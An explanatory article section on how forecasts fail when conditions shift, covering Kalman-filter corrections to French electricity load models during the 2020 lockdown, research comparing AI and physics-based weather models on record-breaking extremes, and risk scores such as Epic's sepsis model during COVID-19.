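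Their starting point was a *generalised additive model*, the type that EDF uses as its main forecasting tool. It adds up a separate effect for each input:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_{t,j}) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the load, each $f_j$ is a smooth curve fitted to past data and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The inputs include temperature, the day of the week, the time of year and the load one day and one week earlier. Obst and colleagues fitted a separate model for each half-hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019.

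From September 2019 to 15 March 2020, the model's average error was 1.39% of load. In the first month of lockdown, from 16 March, it rose to 4.83%, mostly because the model predicted too much demand. From 16 April to 7 June, it fell to 3.12%.

The model's inputs included the previous day's load, which carried some information about the fall in demand, but the model combined it with the old weekly pattern. If load normally rises by 8 GW from Sunday to Monday, for example, the model will forecast most of that rise even when offices stay closed on Monday. During lockdown, load curves on working days came to resemble those of a Saturday, and the day-to-day changes in load that the model had learned no longer applied.

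### How a Kalman filter updates the model

A *Kalman filter* corrects a model's coefficients after every new observation. Obst and colleagues kept the fitted curves fixed and let the filter adjust only the weight on each one. This left ten weights for each half-hour model, few enough to estimate from a handful of new days. With $f(x_t)$ for the list of the curves' values on day $t$ and $\theta_t$ for the list of weights, they assume

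$$y_t = \theta_t^\top f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t.$$

The second equation lets the weights change by a random amount $\eta_t$ from one day to the next. The filter keeps a current estimate of the weights, $\hat\theta_t$, and a matrix $P_t$ that describes how uncertain that estimate is. Each day it goes through four steps.

1. It makes a forecast from the current weights: $\hat{y}_t = \hat\theta_t^\top f(x_t)$.
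2. When the actual load arrives, it calculates the error, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$.
3. It moves the weights by a share of that error:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + K_t e_t, \qquad K_t = \frac{P_t f(x_t)}{f(x_t)^\top P_t f(x_t) + \sigma^2}.$$

4. It updates the uncertainty: $P_{t+1} = P_t - K_t f(x_t)^\top P_t + Q_t$.

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the load, and $Q_t$ sets how far the weights may drift. The *gain* $K_t$ determines how strongly the filter reacts. It is larger when the weights are more uncertain and smaller when the load is noisier. Each observation reduces the uncertainty, and $Q_t$ adds some back.

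A simplified case with one weight shows the effect of these settings. The weight is the average load, which falls from 60 to 52 GW on the first day of lockdown, and $\sigma^2$ is 1. After years of stable data, $P$ might be 0.01. With no drift, the gain is then about 0.01, so an error of 8 GW lowers the next forecast by only 0.08 GW. After seven days of corrections, the forecast is still 7.5 GW too high.

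If the analyst allows a constant drift of $Q = 0.01$, the gain settles at about 0.095. Each daily correction then removes 9.5% of the remaining error, and after seven corrections the forecast is still 4 GW too high. A larger $Q$ would correct the error faster but would also make the forecast follow random noise in normal times.

Obst and colleagues increased the filter's uncertainty, $P$, once, at the start of lockdown. In the simplified case with no drift, adding 1 to $P$ raises the gain to 0.5. The errors on the first four days are 8, 4, 2.7 and 2 GW, and the error falls to 1 GW by the eighth day. As observations accumulate, the gain falls again and the forecast becomes steadier. With this method, someone has to specify when the break occurs, which was easy here because the government had announced the lockdown.

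### How quickly the errors fell

The results on French data follow the same order. The table gives average percentage errors. "Fine-tuning" means adjusting all the coefficients, including those that shape the curves, in small, repeated steps that reduce the error on recent data.

| Method | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
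| Kalman filter, no drift | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, constant drift | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, no drift, added break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Kalman filter, constant drift, added break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Adjustment copied from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Italian adjustment, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
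| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mixture of models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filter without drift or a break was hardly better than the original model in the first month. With both, it removed about 60% of the increase in error in the first month and nearly 90% in the second period. These percentages are approximate because the comparison period was mostly autumn and winter, while the lockdown was in spring.

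The filter with drift and a break improved the forecasts less at first than it did on average. On 16 and 17 March, its root-mean-square error was 2,674 MW, only 11% lower than the original model's 3,005 MW. Like the adaptive prediction intervals, the filter can adjust only after outcomes are known.

The method would have been little use to PJM during Elliott. PJM had to issue its forecast for 24 December before the largest errors appeared, at the evening peak on 23 December. The errors available early on 23 December had the wrong sign, so a filter that reacted strongly to them would have lowered the forecast further, much as PJM's staff did. The French lockdown lasted for weeks, so the filter had time to recover.

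### Borrowing information from Italy

Italy's lockdown began about a week before France's, so Obst and colleagues tried to use Italian data to improve the first forecasts. They fitted a similar model to Italian load, measured how its coefficients changed in lockdown, scaled those changes to the size of French demand and added them to the French model. On the first two days, the adjusted model had an error of 1,984 MW, 34% below the original model's.

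The advantage disappeared in the second month, when Italian demand recovered faster than French demand and the copied adjustment produced an error of 6.09%, almost twice that of the model with no adjustment. Fine-tuning on French data corrected this. The Italian data was most useful before local data existed, and continuing to rely on it made the forecasts worse.

Obst and colleagues also combined 12 models in a mixture that gives more weight to those that have recently improved the combined forecast. One model treated every day as a Saturday. It forecast poorly on its own, but it underestimated demand while the others overestimated it. Including it reduced the mixture's error from 3.01% to 2.54% in the first month, but increased it from 1.44% to 1.49% in the second period. They added this model after seeing that lockdown load curves resembled those of Saturdays, so the gain in the first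 month probably overstates what a forecaster could have achieved on 16 March.

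## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking events

For decades, load models used weather forecasts from physics-based models. Since 2022, machine-learning models trained on past weather have matched or beaten those models on most average scores, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its own machine-learning model, the AIFS, operationally since February 2025. Average scores are a poor measure of how well a model forecasts record-breaking weather, which by definition falls outside the range of past data for its location.

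### Forecasts from equations and from past weather

A physics-based model starts from an *analysis*, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines recent observations with an earlier short forecast. It then solves the equations of atmospheric motion forward in small time steps. These equations still apply in record-breaking weather. However, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) points out that physics-based models also have limits. Processes such as convection are too small for the model's grid, and the approximate formulas used in their place may work less well in extreme conditions.

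An AI weather model learns from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that a forecasting centre makes by running one fixed version of its physics-based model over decades of old observations. Most developers use ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5. The AI model is typically trained to predict the state of the whole atmosphere six hours ahead, with its weights adjusted to reduce the error. To forecast further ahead, it takes each prediction as its next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. It runs at least 10,000 times faster than a physics-based model. It still relies on physics-based models for its training data and usually for the analysis it starts from, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026).

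### Cyclones removed from the training data

Researchers can test extrapolation directly by deleting the extremes from a model's training data and checking whether it still forecasts them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model from Nvidia. They measured a cyclone's strength by its sea-level air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every sample in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed about a quarter of the samples and roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones.

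Sun and colleagues also trained one version on the full data and another on data with the same number of samples removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept. For two more versions, they removed the strong cyclones of only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random starts, which made 25 models, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting states for each cyclone.

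The forecasts of Hurricane Lee in September 2023 are typical. The storm's pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa. The model trained on the full data, including strong cyclones, predicted a pressure below 970 hPa, the level that corresponds to Category 5 in ERA5, in almost all its forecasts, but about a day late. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted in every forecast that the storm would weaken at first and then slowly strengthen, with the pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. When its forecasts began after a cyclone's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, this version predicted that the cyclone would weaken, back towards the pressures in its training data. A version trained with samples removed at random did about as well as the full one, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

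The usual checks did not reveal the failure. All versions had similar scores for global weather, and the version trained without strong cyclones forecast weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones about as well as the full version. None of its ensemble runs, from five random starts and 51 starting states, reproduced the lowest observed pressures. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

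The reduced training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics, but these did not help the model. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain why in an article for *SIAM News*. Low pressure is closely linked to strong wind in the tropics, but other influences weaken that link in the middle latitudes, where very low pressure may occur with little wind. A Category 5 cyclone therefore had a combination of pressure and wind that was unfamiliar to the model, although its pressure alone was within the range of the global data.

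Including strong cyclones from another ocean in the training data did help. The two versions trained without one basin's cyclones predicted that all the tested storms in that basin would intensify, and many of their forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without that basin's cyclones did about as well as the full model. The model could instead have learned that strong cyclones occur only in the Atlantic, because its inputs implicitly reveal the location.

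Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts satisfied a basic law of cyclones, the balance between the pressure gradient and the forces on the rotating wind. The forecasts did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre. But neither did those of the full version, which forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so the missing balance cannot by itself explain the failure.

The experiment used one model and one type of storm, and newer models forecast cyclones much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational ones beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than across the globe as a whole. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model trained on both analyses and a dedicated cyclone database, and reports that it forecasts intensity better than specialised regional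 models. Neither result contradicts Sun and colleagues, because these models had strong cyclones in their training data. Nobody has reported repeating the deletion experiment on them.

### Record rain in Dubai

The exchange between ocean basins suggests that a model can forecast a local record if it has learned from similar weather elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, examines a real case. On 16 April 2024, a storm brought an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to a 100 by 100 km square around Dubai. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted a peak above 50 mm. A third model, FuXi, got the timing and location right but predicted less than 33 mm.

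Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can forecast such an event. It can learn from weaker events at the same place, which they call *extrapolation*, or from equally strong or stronger events elsewhere that have the same physical causes, which they call *translocation*. The Dubai rain came from an extratropical cyclone, and the training data contained many such storms with as much rain or more between 20°N and 50°N. Neither the wind nor the humidity over Dubai was unprecedented on its own, but the local data lacked the combination of the two, which carried an exceptional amount of moisture northwards. That combination had occurred elsewhere.

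The evidence for translocation is less direct for the Dubai rain than for the cyclones. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms would have taken too much computation. Instead, Sun and colleagues traced which regions of the input influenced the Dubai forecast and continued training the models on an altered dataset. Both analyses pointed to translocation, and they found no evidence of extrapolation. Similar storms in the training data are evidently not enough for an accurate forecast, since FuXi was trained on data from the same years and still forecast too little rain. They also found that the models forecast some of the world's heaviest rain poorly even when the training data contained comparable events. They attribute this partly to the rarity of such events and partly to neural networks' difficulty with small-scale features.

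### Records in thousands of places

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested records systematically, and *Science Advances* published the work in 2026. They divided the globe into cells of a quarter of a degree. For each cell $g$ and calendar month $m$, the heat record is the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017:

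$$r_{g,m} = \max_{t \in m} x_{g,t}.$$

They defined records for cold and wind in the same way. Each value from the test years, 2018 and 2020, that went beyond the earlier record counted as a record-breaking event. The 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of independent weather events is far smaller, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

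Because these records are local and monthly, they are a milder test than removing all strong cyclones from the training data. A January record of 15 °C, for example, is below ordinary summer temperatures in the same grid cell, and other cells have had warmer Januaries. The model has therefore trained on such temperatures, though possibly not on the combination of weather conditions that produced the record.

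Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with HRES, the high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. Over all days of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The AI models also predicted too few records. Their heat forecasts were too cool and their cold forecasts too warm, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, while HRES's temperature error stayed nearly constant. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as though they had a soft upper limit near the most extreme training value, and suggested several remedies, including training on simulated extremes.

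### The effect of selecting extremes afterwards

Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. One of them, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026), argues that underprediction can grow with the margin by which an event breaks the record, even if the model has no upper limit.

GraphCast and the other two models are *deterministic*, meaning they give a single value. Their developers trained them mainly to keep average errors small. With squared error, the best single value is the average of the possible outcomes, given the available information. Suppose that on many July days this information leaves five outcomes equally likely: 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 °C. The ideal forecast is then 40 °C, and its errors cancel out over all such days. But the days that broke a record of 40 °C averaged 41.5 °C, so the forecast was 1.5 °C too low on average for those days. On the days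 that broke the record by more than 1 °C, it was 2 °C too low.

In general, if $Z$ is the outcome, $\mu$ the ideal mean forecast and $u$ a threshold that the outcome may or may not exceed, then for given forecast information

$$E[\mu - Z \mid Z > u] = \mu - E[Z \mid Z > u] < 0.$$

Raising $u$ removes the lowest selected outcomes, so their average rises or stays the same, while $\mu$ does not change. The pattern Zhang and colleagues found is therefore not proof of a limit, but it doesn't rule one out either, since a model with a real limit would show the same pattern.

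In the second study, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing HRES with a deterministic AI model on extremes mistakes a difference in forecast type for a difference in quality. HRES is a single physical run, which may produce any of the possible outcomes, whereas a deterministic AI model estimates their average.

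However, that difference cannot fully explain HRES's advantage. In the July example, a physical run that lands on one of the five outcomes at random also averages 40 °C, so on the record days it is too low by 1.5 °C on average, as the mean forecast is. Such a run would also be above the mean about as often as below it, but Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases. HRES must therefore have contained more information about those days, run warmer than the ensemble in general, or shared errors with the data used to check it.

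### Which data count as the truth

Van Velthoven and colleagues found strong signs of shared errors. Zhang and colleagues had mostly checked the AI models against ERA5, but HRES against its own starting analysis. *Beyond the record* repeats the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and checks every model against both. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of two-day forecasts for events that broke a record in ERA5.

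| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

The ranking of the four models' temperature forecasts depends largely on the dataset used to verify them, whether or not the event is a record. When the same forecasts of record heat are verified against both datasets, HRES ranks worst against ERA5 and best against its own analysis. The same reversal occurs for cold records and on ordinary days. On ordinary days, GraphCast's temperature error is 0.98 °C against ERA5 and 1.36 °C against the HRES analysis, while HRES's error is 1.60 °C against ERA5 and 0.96 °C against its own analysis.

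For wind, HRES had the smallest error on observed records in every comparison. Smoothing may contribute to this, because averaging over several possible storm positions lowers the forecast peak wind.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism and also compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using the HRES analysis as the common reference. HRES still did better on records. To avoid selecting events by outcome, they also tested events where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES again did better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues selected heat events that both HRES and an AI model had forecast as records, the ranking still depended on the reference data. The case against deterministic AI models is therefore reasonably firm for peak winds but unsettled for temperature.

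### A score that counts false alarms

As a remedy, both October studies recommend comparing probabilities. If 10 of an ensemble's 50 runs exceed the record, the forecast gives a 20% chance of a new record, even if the average of the runs is well below the old one. Such forecasts need a score that measures performance on extremes without selecting days by their outcome. A score calculated only on days when a record fell would reward a forecaster who always predicted records. Statisticians call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*.

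The *threshold-weighted* score avoids it by keeping every day and looking only at the part of the forecast above a threshold $u$ fixed in advance. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature is at most $z$, and $x$ is the actual temperature, the score for one day is

$$\int_u^\infty \big[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\big]^2\, dz,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}$ is 1 if the actual temperature is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

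Suppose the record is 40 °C and, on days with a certain weather pattern, the temperature reaches 42 °C one time in ten and 38 °C otherwise. The forecast with the correct probabilities has $F = 0.9$ between 40 and 42 °C. It scores $0.9^2 \times 2 = 1.62$ on a record day and $0.1^2 \times 2 = 0.02$ on any other day.

| Forecast | Score on a record day | Score on other days | Average over ten days |
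|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 42 °C, otherwise 38 °C | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Always 42 °C | 0 | 2 | 1.80 |
| Always 38 °C | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |

When only record days are scored, the forecaster who always predicts 42 °C looks perfect. Over all ten days, the correct probabilities score best, and always predicting 42 °C scores by far the worst. The correct probabilities score only slightly better than never predicting a record, because nine of the ten days have no record.

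### AI ensembles beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues applied this score to four AI ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast. They compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on forecasts made two to ten days ahead over land in 2022. They took the records from ERA5 for 1979 to 2021, and no model's training data extended beyond 2021. They then raised the threshold beyond the record in steps of *depth*. Each step is one standard deviation of the year-to-year variation in that month's maximum, so a depth of 2 means a record broken by two standard deviations.

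When checked against ERA5, all four AI ensembles forecast temperature better than the physics-based ensemble. At the old record, their scores two days ahead were 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. At ten days, the lead shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For heat, the lead grew with depth. At a depth of 2, it was 55% to 62% two days ahead, whereas a hard limit on the forecasts would suggest that the lead should shrink with depth.

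The AI models' results for wind were mixed. ArchesWeatherGen did better than the physics-based ensemble at every depth and forecast length. WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 16% better than the ensemble in two-day forecasts at the old record, but nearly 5% worse in ten-day forecasts at a depth of 2. GenCast-mini was 29% worse than the ensemble even in two-day forecasts at the old record.

WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted score for deep heat records was 61% better than the physics-based ensemble's, but there is little direct evidence behind this lead. Only 28 of the 5,129 heat cases beyond the old record reached a depth of 2, and several may belong to the same heatwave, since a case is one grid cell at one time. Most of the improvement came from days without such a record. The ensemble gave deep heat records about eight times as much probability as their actual frequency justified, and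 these false alarms worsened its score. WeatherNext 2 gave them about two-thirds of the right probability. On the 28 actual cases, its forecasts were 18% worse than the ensemble's, measured over the whole range of temperatures.

Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting rare events, and it benefits an operator who pays for extra reserves at each warning. But it does not show that a model can predict a record when the weather is heading for one. The cold results are better evidence of that ability. At a depth of 2, two days ahead, all four AI ensembles had better (lower) threshold-weighted scores than the physics-based ensemble on the cold records that occurred. WeatherNext 2's average score on these cases was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

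The results also depend on the reference dataset. When Van Velthoven and colleagues replaced ERA5 with the HRES analysis, the AI ensembles other than WeatherNext 2 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the old heat record. With one exception, they did better than it further above the record. WeatherNext 2 is the only one of the four AI ensembles also trained on HRES analyses. But the thresholds still came from ERA5, whose climate differs somewhat from that of the current physics-based model. Over tropical land, for instance, monthly maxima are about one standard deviation lower in the HRES analysis than in ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues accept that this mismatch may explain part of the AI ensembles' growing lead.

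They also limit their claim about extrapolation. A new local record may resemble conditions that a global model has learned from elsewhere, as in Dubai. Their results show that AI ensembles can give useful probabilities for locally unprecedented temperatures, but not what would happen with weather unlike anything in the global data, which only the cyclone experiment tested.

### A second study of record heat

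Wessel and colleagues also examined forecasts over land in 2022, but only for heat, on a finer grid and up to five days ahead. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, using the HRES analysis as the reference. In forecasting whether a record would occur three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the physics-based ensemble and WeatherGen scored 21% better.

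Between 39% and 45% of the observed records were above every run of the physics-based ensemble, depending on the forecast length. For the AI ensembles, the share was 9% to 17% with WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% with WeatherGen. On 19 July 2022, when the United Kingdom first reached 40 °C, the temperature in London was above every run the physics-based ensemble had produced 36 and 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the one observed in London, but at first overestimated the heat in Brussels.

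A simple statistical correction removed much of this gap. National weather services rarely issue raw model output, so Wessel and colleagues also used the physics-based ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019 to adjust its average and spread. After that, only 9% to 16% of records were above all its runs, about the same as for the AI ensembles. Many of the misses therefore came from a bias and too narrow a spread, which are easy to correct, rather than from an inability of the equations to produce record heat. However, the adjusted ensemble overpredicted records, and it still scored clearly worse than the AI models at predicting whether they would occur.

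The two October studies found opposite errors in the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that records occurred 48% more often than it predicted, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted deep records far too often. The studies used different grids, depths and reference data. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. When they used ERA5 as the reference, the AI models in their study lost most of their lead and fell behind on some night-time forecasts.

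Wessel and colleagues also tested the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble for records three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days, while WeatherGen was 7% and 16% better. These gains are smaller than those on the grid, but they are stronger evidence because neither AI model was trained directly on the station records. Even so, half of the station records exceeded every AI forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues state that their results do not rule out a limit to extrapolation.

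Peer-reviewed evidence still favours physics-based models for forecasting record-breaking events. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies published by the end of October 2026, excluding preprints such as these two. Only a few of the studies examined record-breaking events, and almost all of those tested deterministic models.

The review includes a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, during the same outbreak as Winter Storm Elliott. Temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, consistent with ERCOT's complaint that the cold came faster than forecast. But the AI models did not reproduce the sharp drop in temperature at the front. Researchers who studied the case suspect that the models had simply learned the usual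 speed of such fronts, in which case their forecasts would have been wrong for an unusually slow one.

### Better analyses and worse forecasts

AI weather models can also leave their training range when the weather is normal, because ECMWF regularly upgrades the physics-based model that produces their starting analyses. ERA5 uses Cycle 41r2, the version that was operational in 2016. Before introducing Cycle 50r1 in 2026, ECMWF tested how the change would affect the AI models it was running (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). It ran each model from both the old and the new analyses for 21 January to 20 March 2026 and compared the errors. ECMWF checked each set of forecasts against analyses from the same cycle, and surface values against weather stations.

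The physics-based model itself improved. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet stayed about the same. GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and version 1.1 of ECMWF's own AIFS got worse.

Developers had used more recent operational analyses to fine-tune the three models that got worse, to close the gap between ERA5 and the data that the models receive in use. For AIFS 1.1, those analyses ran from January 2016 to January 2023. If the old analyses were 0.5 °C too cold over some region, fine-tuning could teach a model to add 0.5 °C there, which would improve its forecasts. If an upgrade then removed the cold bias from the analyses, the model would still add 0.5 °C and its forecasts would be too warm. A model without fine-tuning would not have learned the correction, so the upgrade would affect it less. However, fine-tuning usually produces the most accurate forecasts as long as the analyses stay the same.

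Averaged over the northern hemisphere, the models' bias was similar before and after the change. But a map of GraphCast's six-day forecasts showed colder temperatures and larger errors over north-eastern Europe and Russia. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that a new treatment of sea ice in Cycle 50r1 may be responsible.

An upgrade, unlike a record heatwave, has a planned date, and ECMWF could produce the new analyses in advance. It added prototype data from Cycle 50r1 to the fine-tuning of AIFS version 2. It also stopped running the four external models in real time, partly because of the test and partly because newer models had overtaken them. It warned that other organisations that fine-tune their models on ECMWF's analyses should expect similar effects.

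## Risk scores and price estimates when conditions change

Banks and hospitals act on *risk scores*, which are numerical estimates of how likely an event is, such as a loan default or a serious infection. When conditions change, these scores can be wrong for months before anyone has the outcomes to show it. A weather service finds out within days how far off its forecast was, but a bank may wait a year or more to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

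### Why a bad score looks normal

Many risk scores come from logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs into a total $z$ and converts it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

$p$ stays between 0 and 1 however extreme the inputs are. Suppose a lender uses $z = -4 + 4r$, where $r$ is the share of income that an applicant spends on debt. At $r = 0.3$, the score is 5.7%. If a data supplier starts sending monthly income where the model expects annual income, $r$ becomes 3.6 and the score rises to 99.997%, which is high but still a valid probability. The opposite mistake would lower $r$ to 0.025 and the score to 2%, and the applicant would look like a safe borrower. By contrast, a dispatcher would immediately be alarmed by a demand forecast that was wrong by a factor of 12.

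A single outcome rarely shows that a risk score is wrong. A patient with a score of 10% may fall ill even if the score was right. Analysts therefore check *calibration*, or whether about 10% of all patients with scores near 10% develop the condition. This requires many patients with known outcomes, which may take time. If a lender counts a loan as bad when the borrower defaults within 12 months, it has no complete outcomes for March's loans until the following March. By then, a lender making 1,000 loans a month will have made about 12,000 more.

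Acting on a score also affects which outcomes the organisation records. A lender that rejects everyone with a predicted default risk above 10% will notice if approved borrowers default more often than predicted, but not if the rejected applicants would have repaid. In a hospital, treatment can change the outcome. If doctors treat every patient with a high score and treatment prevents half the cases, patients whose risk would be 27% without treatment will have a recorded rate of about 14%.

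### When a condition becomes more common

Suppose the base rate of a condition rises from 5% in the training data to 15%, and nothing else changes. The correction is easiest in *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If $\pi$ is the old base rate and $\pi'$ the new one, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

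The old base odds are 5/95 and the new ones 15/85, so every patient's odds rise by a factor of 3.35. A score of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.111. Multiplying these by 3.35 gives 0.373, a probability of 27%.

| Score | Actual risk after the change |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 50% | 77% |

The ranking of patients stays the same, so the change does not affect the most common measure of quality, the *area under the curve* (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC stays the same because the scores within each group have not changed.

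A calibration check can find the problem, but it often misses it when the sample is small. Among 20 patients who each have a predicted risk of 10%, five or more cases would occur only 4% of the time if the predictions were right, so an analyst might use five cases as the alarm level. But if the true risk were 27%, fewer than five cases would still occur about a third of the time.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

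Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of medical record software, to score patients for it. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 in four health systems. They aligned the hospitals' timelines by the date of their first COVID-19 case. They defined an alert as a score of 6 or more out of 100 and counted at most one per patient per day.

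| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before and the third week after the first case, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Tracking only the number of alerts would have shown the change late. One week after the first case, that number was slightly lower than before because there were fewer patients, even though the share of patients with an alert was already rising.

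That share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would have raised the share only to 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from patients whose condition was worse.

A higher base rate of sepsis is also unlikely to explain the rise by itself. An earlier validation found that the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases at the same cut-off. If it also flagged 8% of other patients, and one patient in 20 had sepsis, it would flag about 9% of patients overall. For that share to reach 21% through the base rate alone, about half of all patients would need to have sepsis. This calculation is rough because the 33% refers to whole hospital stays and the alert shares to single days,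 but it suggests that the patients' clinical data also differed. That is plausible because COVID-19, like sepsis, causes fever and rapid breathing.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so their data show that workload increased, but not necessarily that the model became less accurate. They add that even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had complained that there were too many.

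### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced logistic regression with boosted trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patient data. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to local data. For a fair comparison, they set each health system's cut-off at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

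| Health system | Sepsis rate | Cut-off score | AUC | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in all four systems. With the old version, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of flagged visits involved sepsis. But a given score still meant different things in different systems. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

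The study's outcome data also depended on clinical decisions. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a case that both the model and the doctors missed would count as a correct all-clear. Alerts may also prompt doctors to order the tests that define a case, which would make the model look better. The recorded sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

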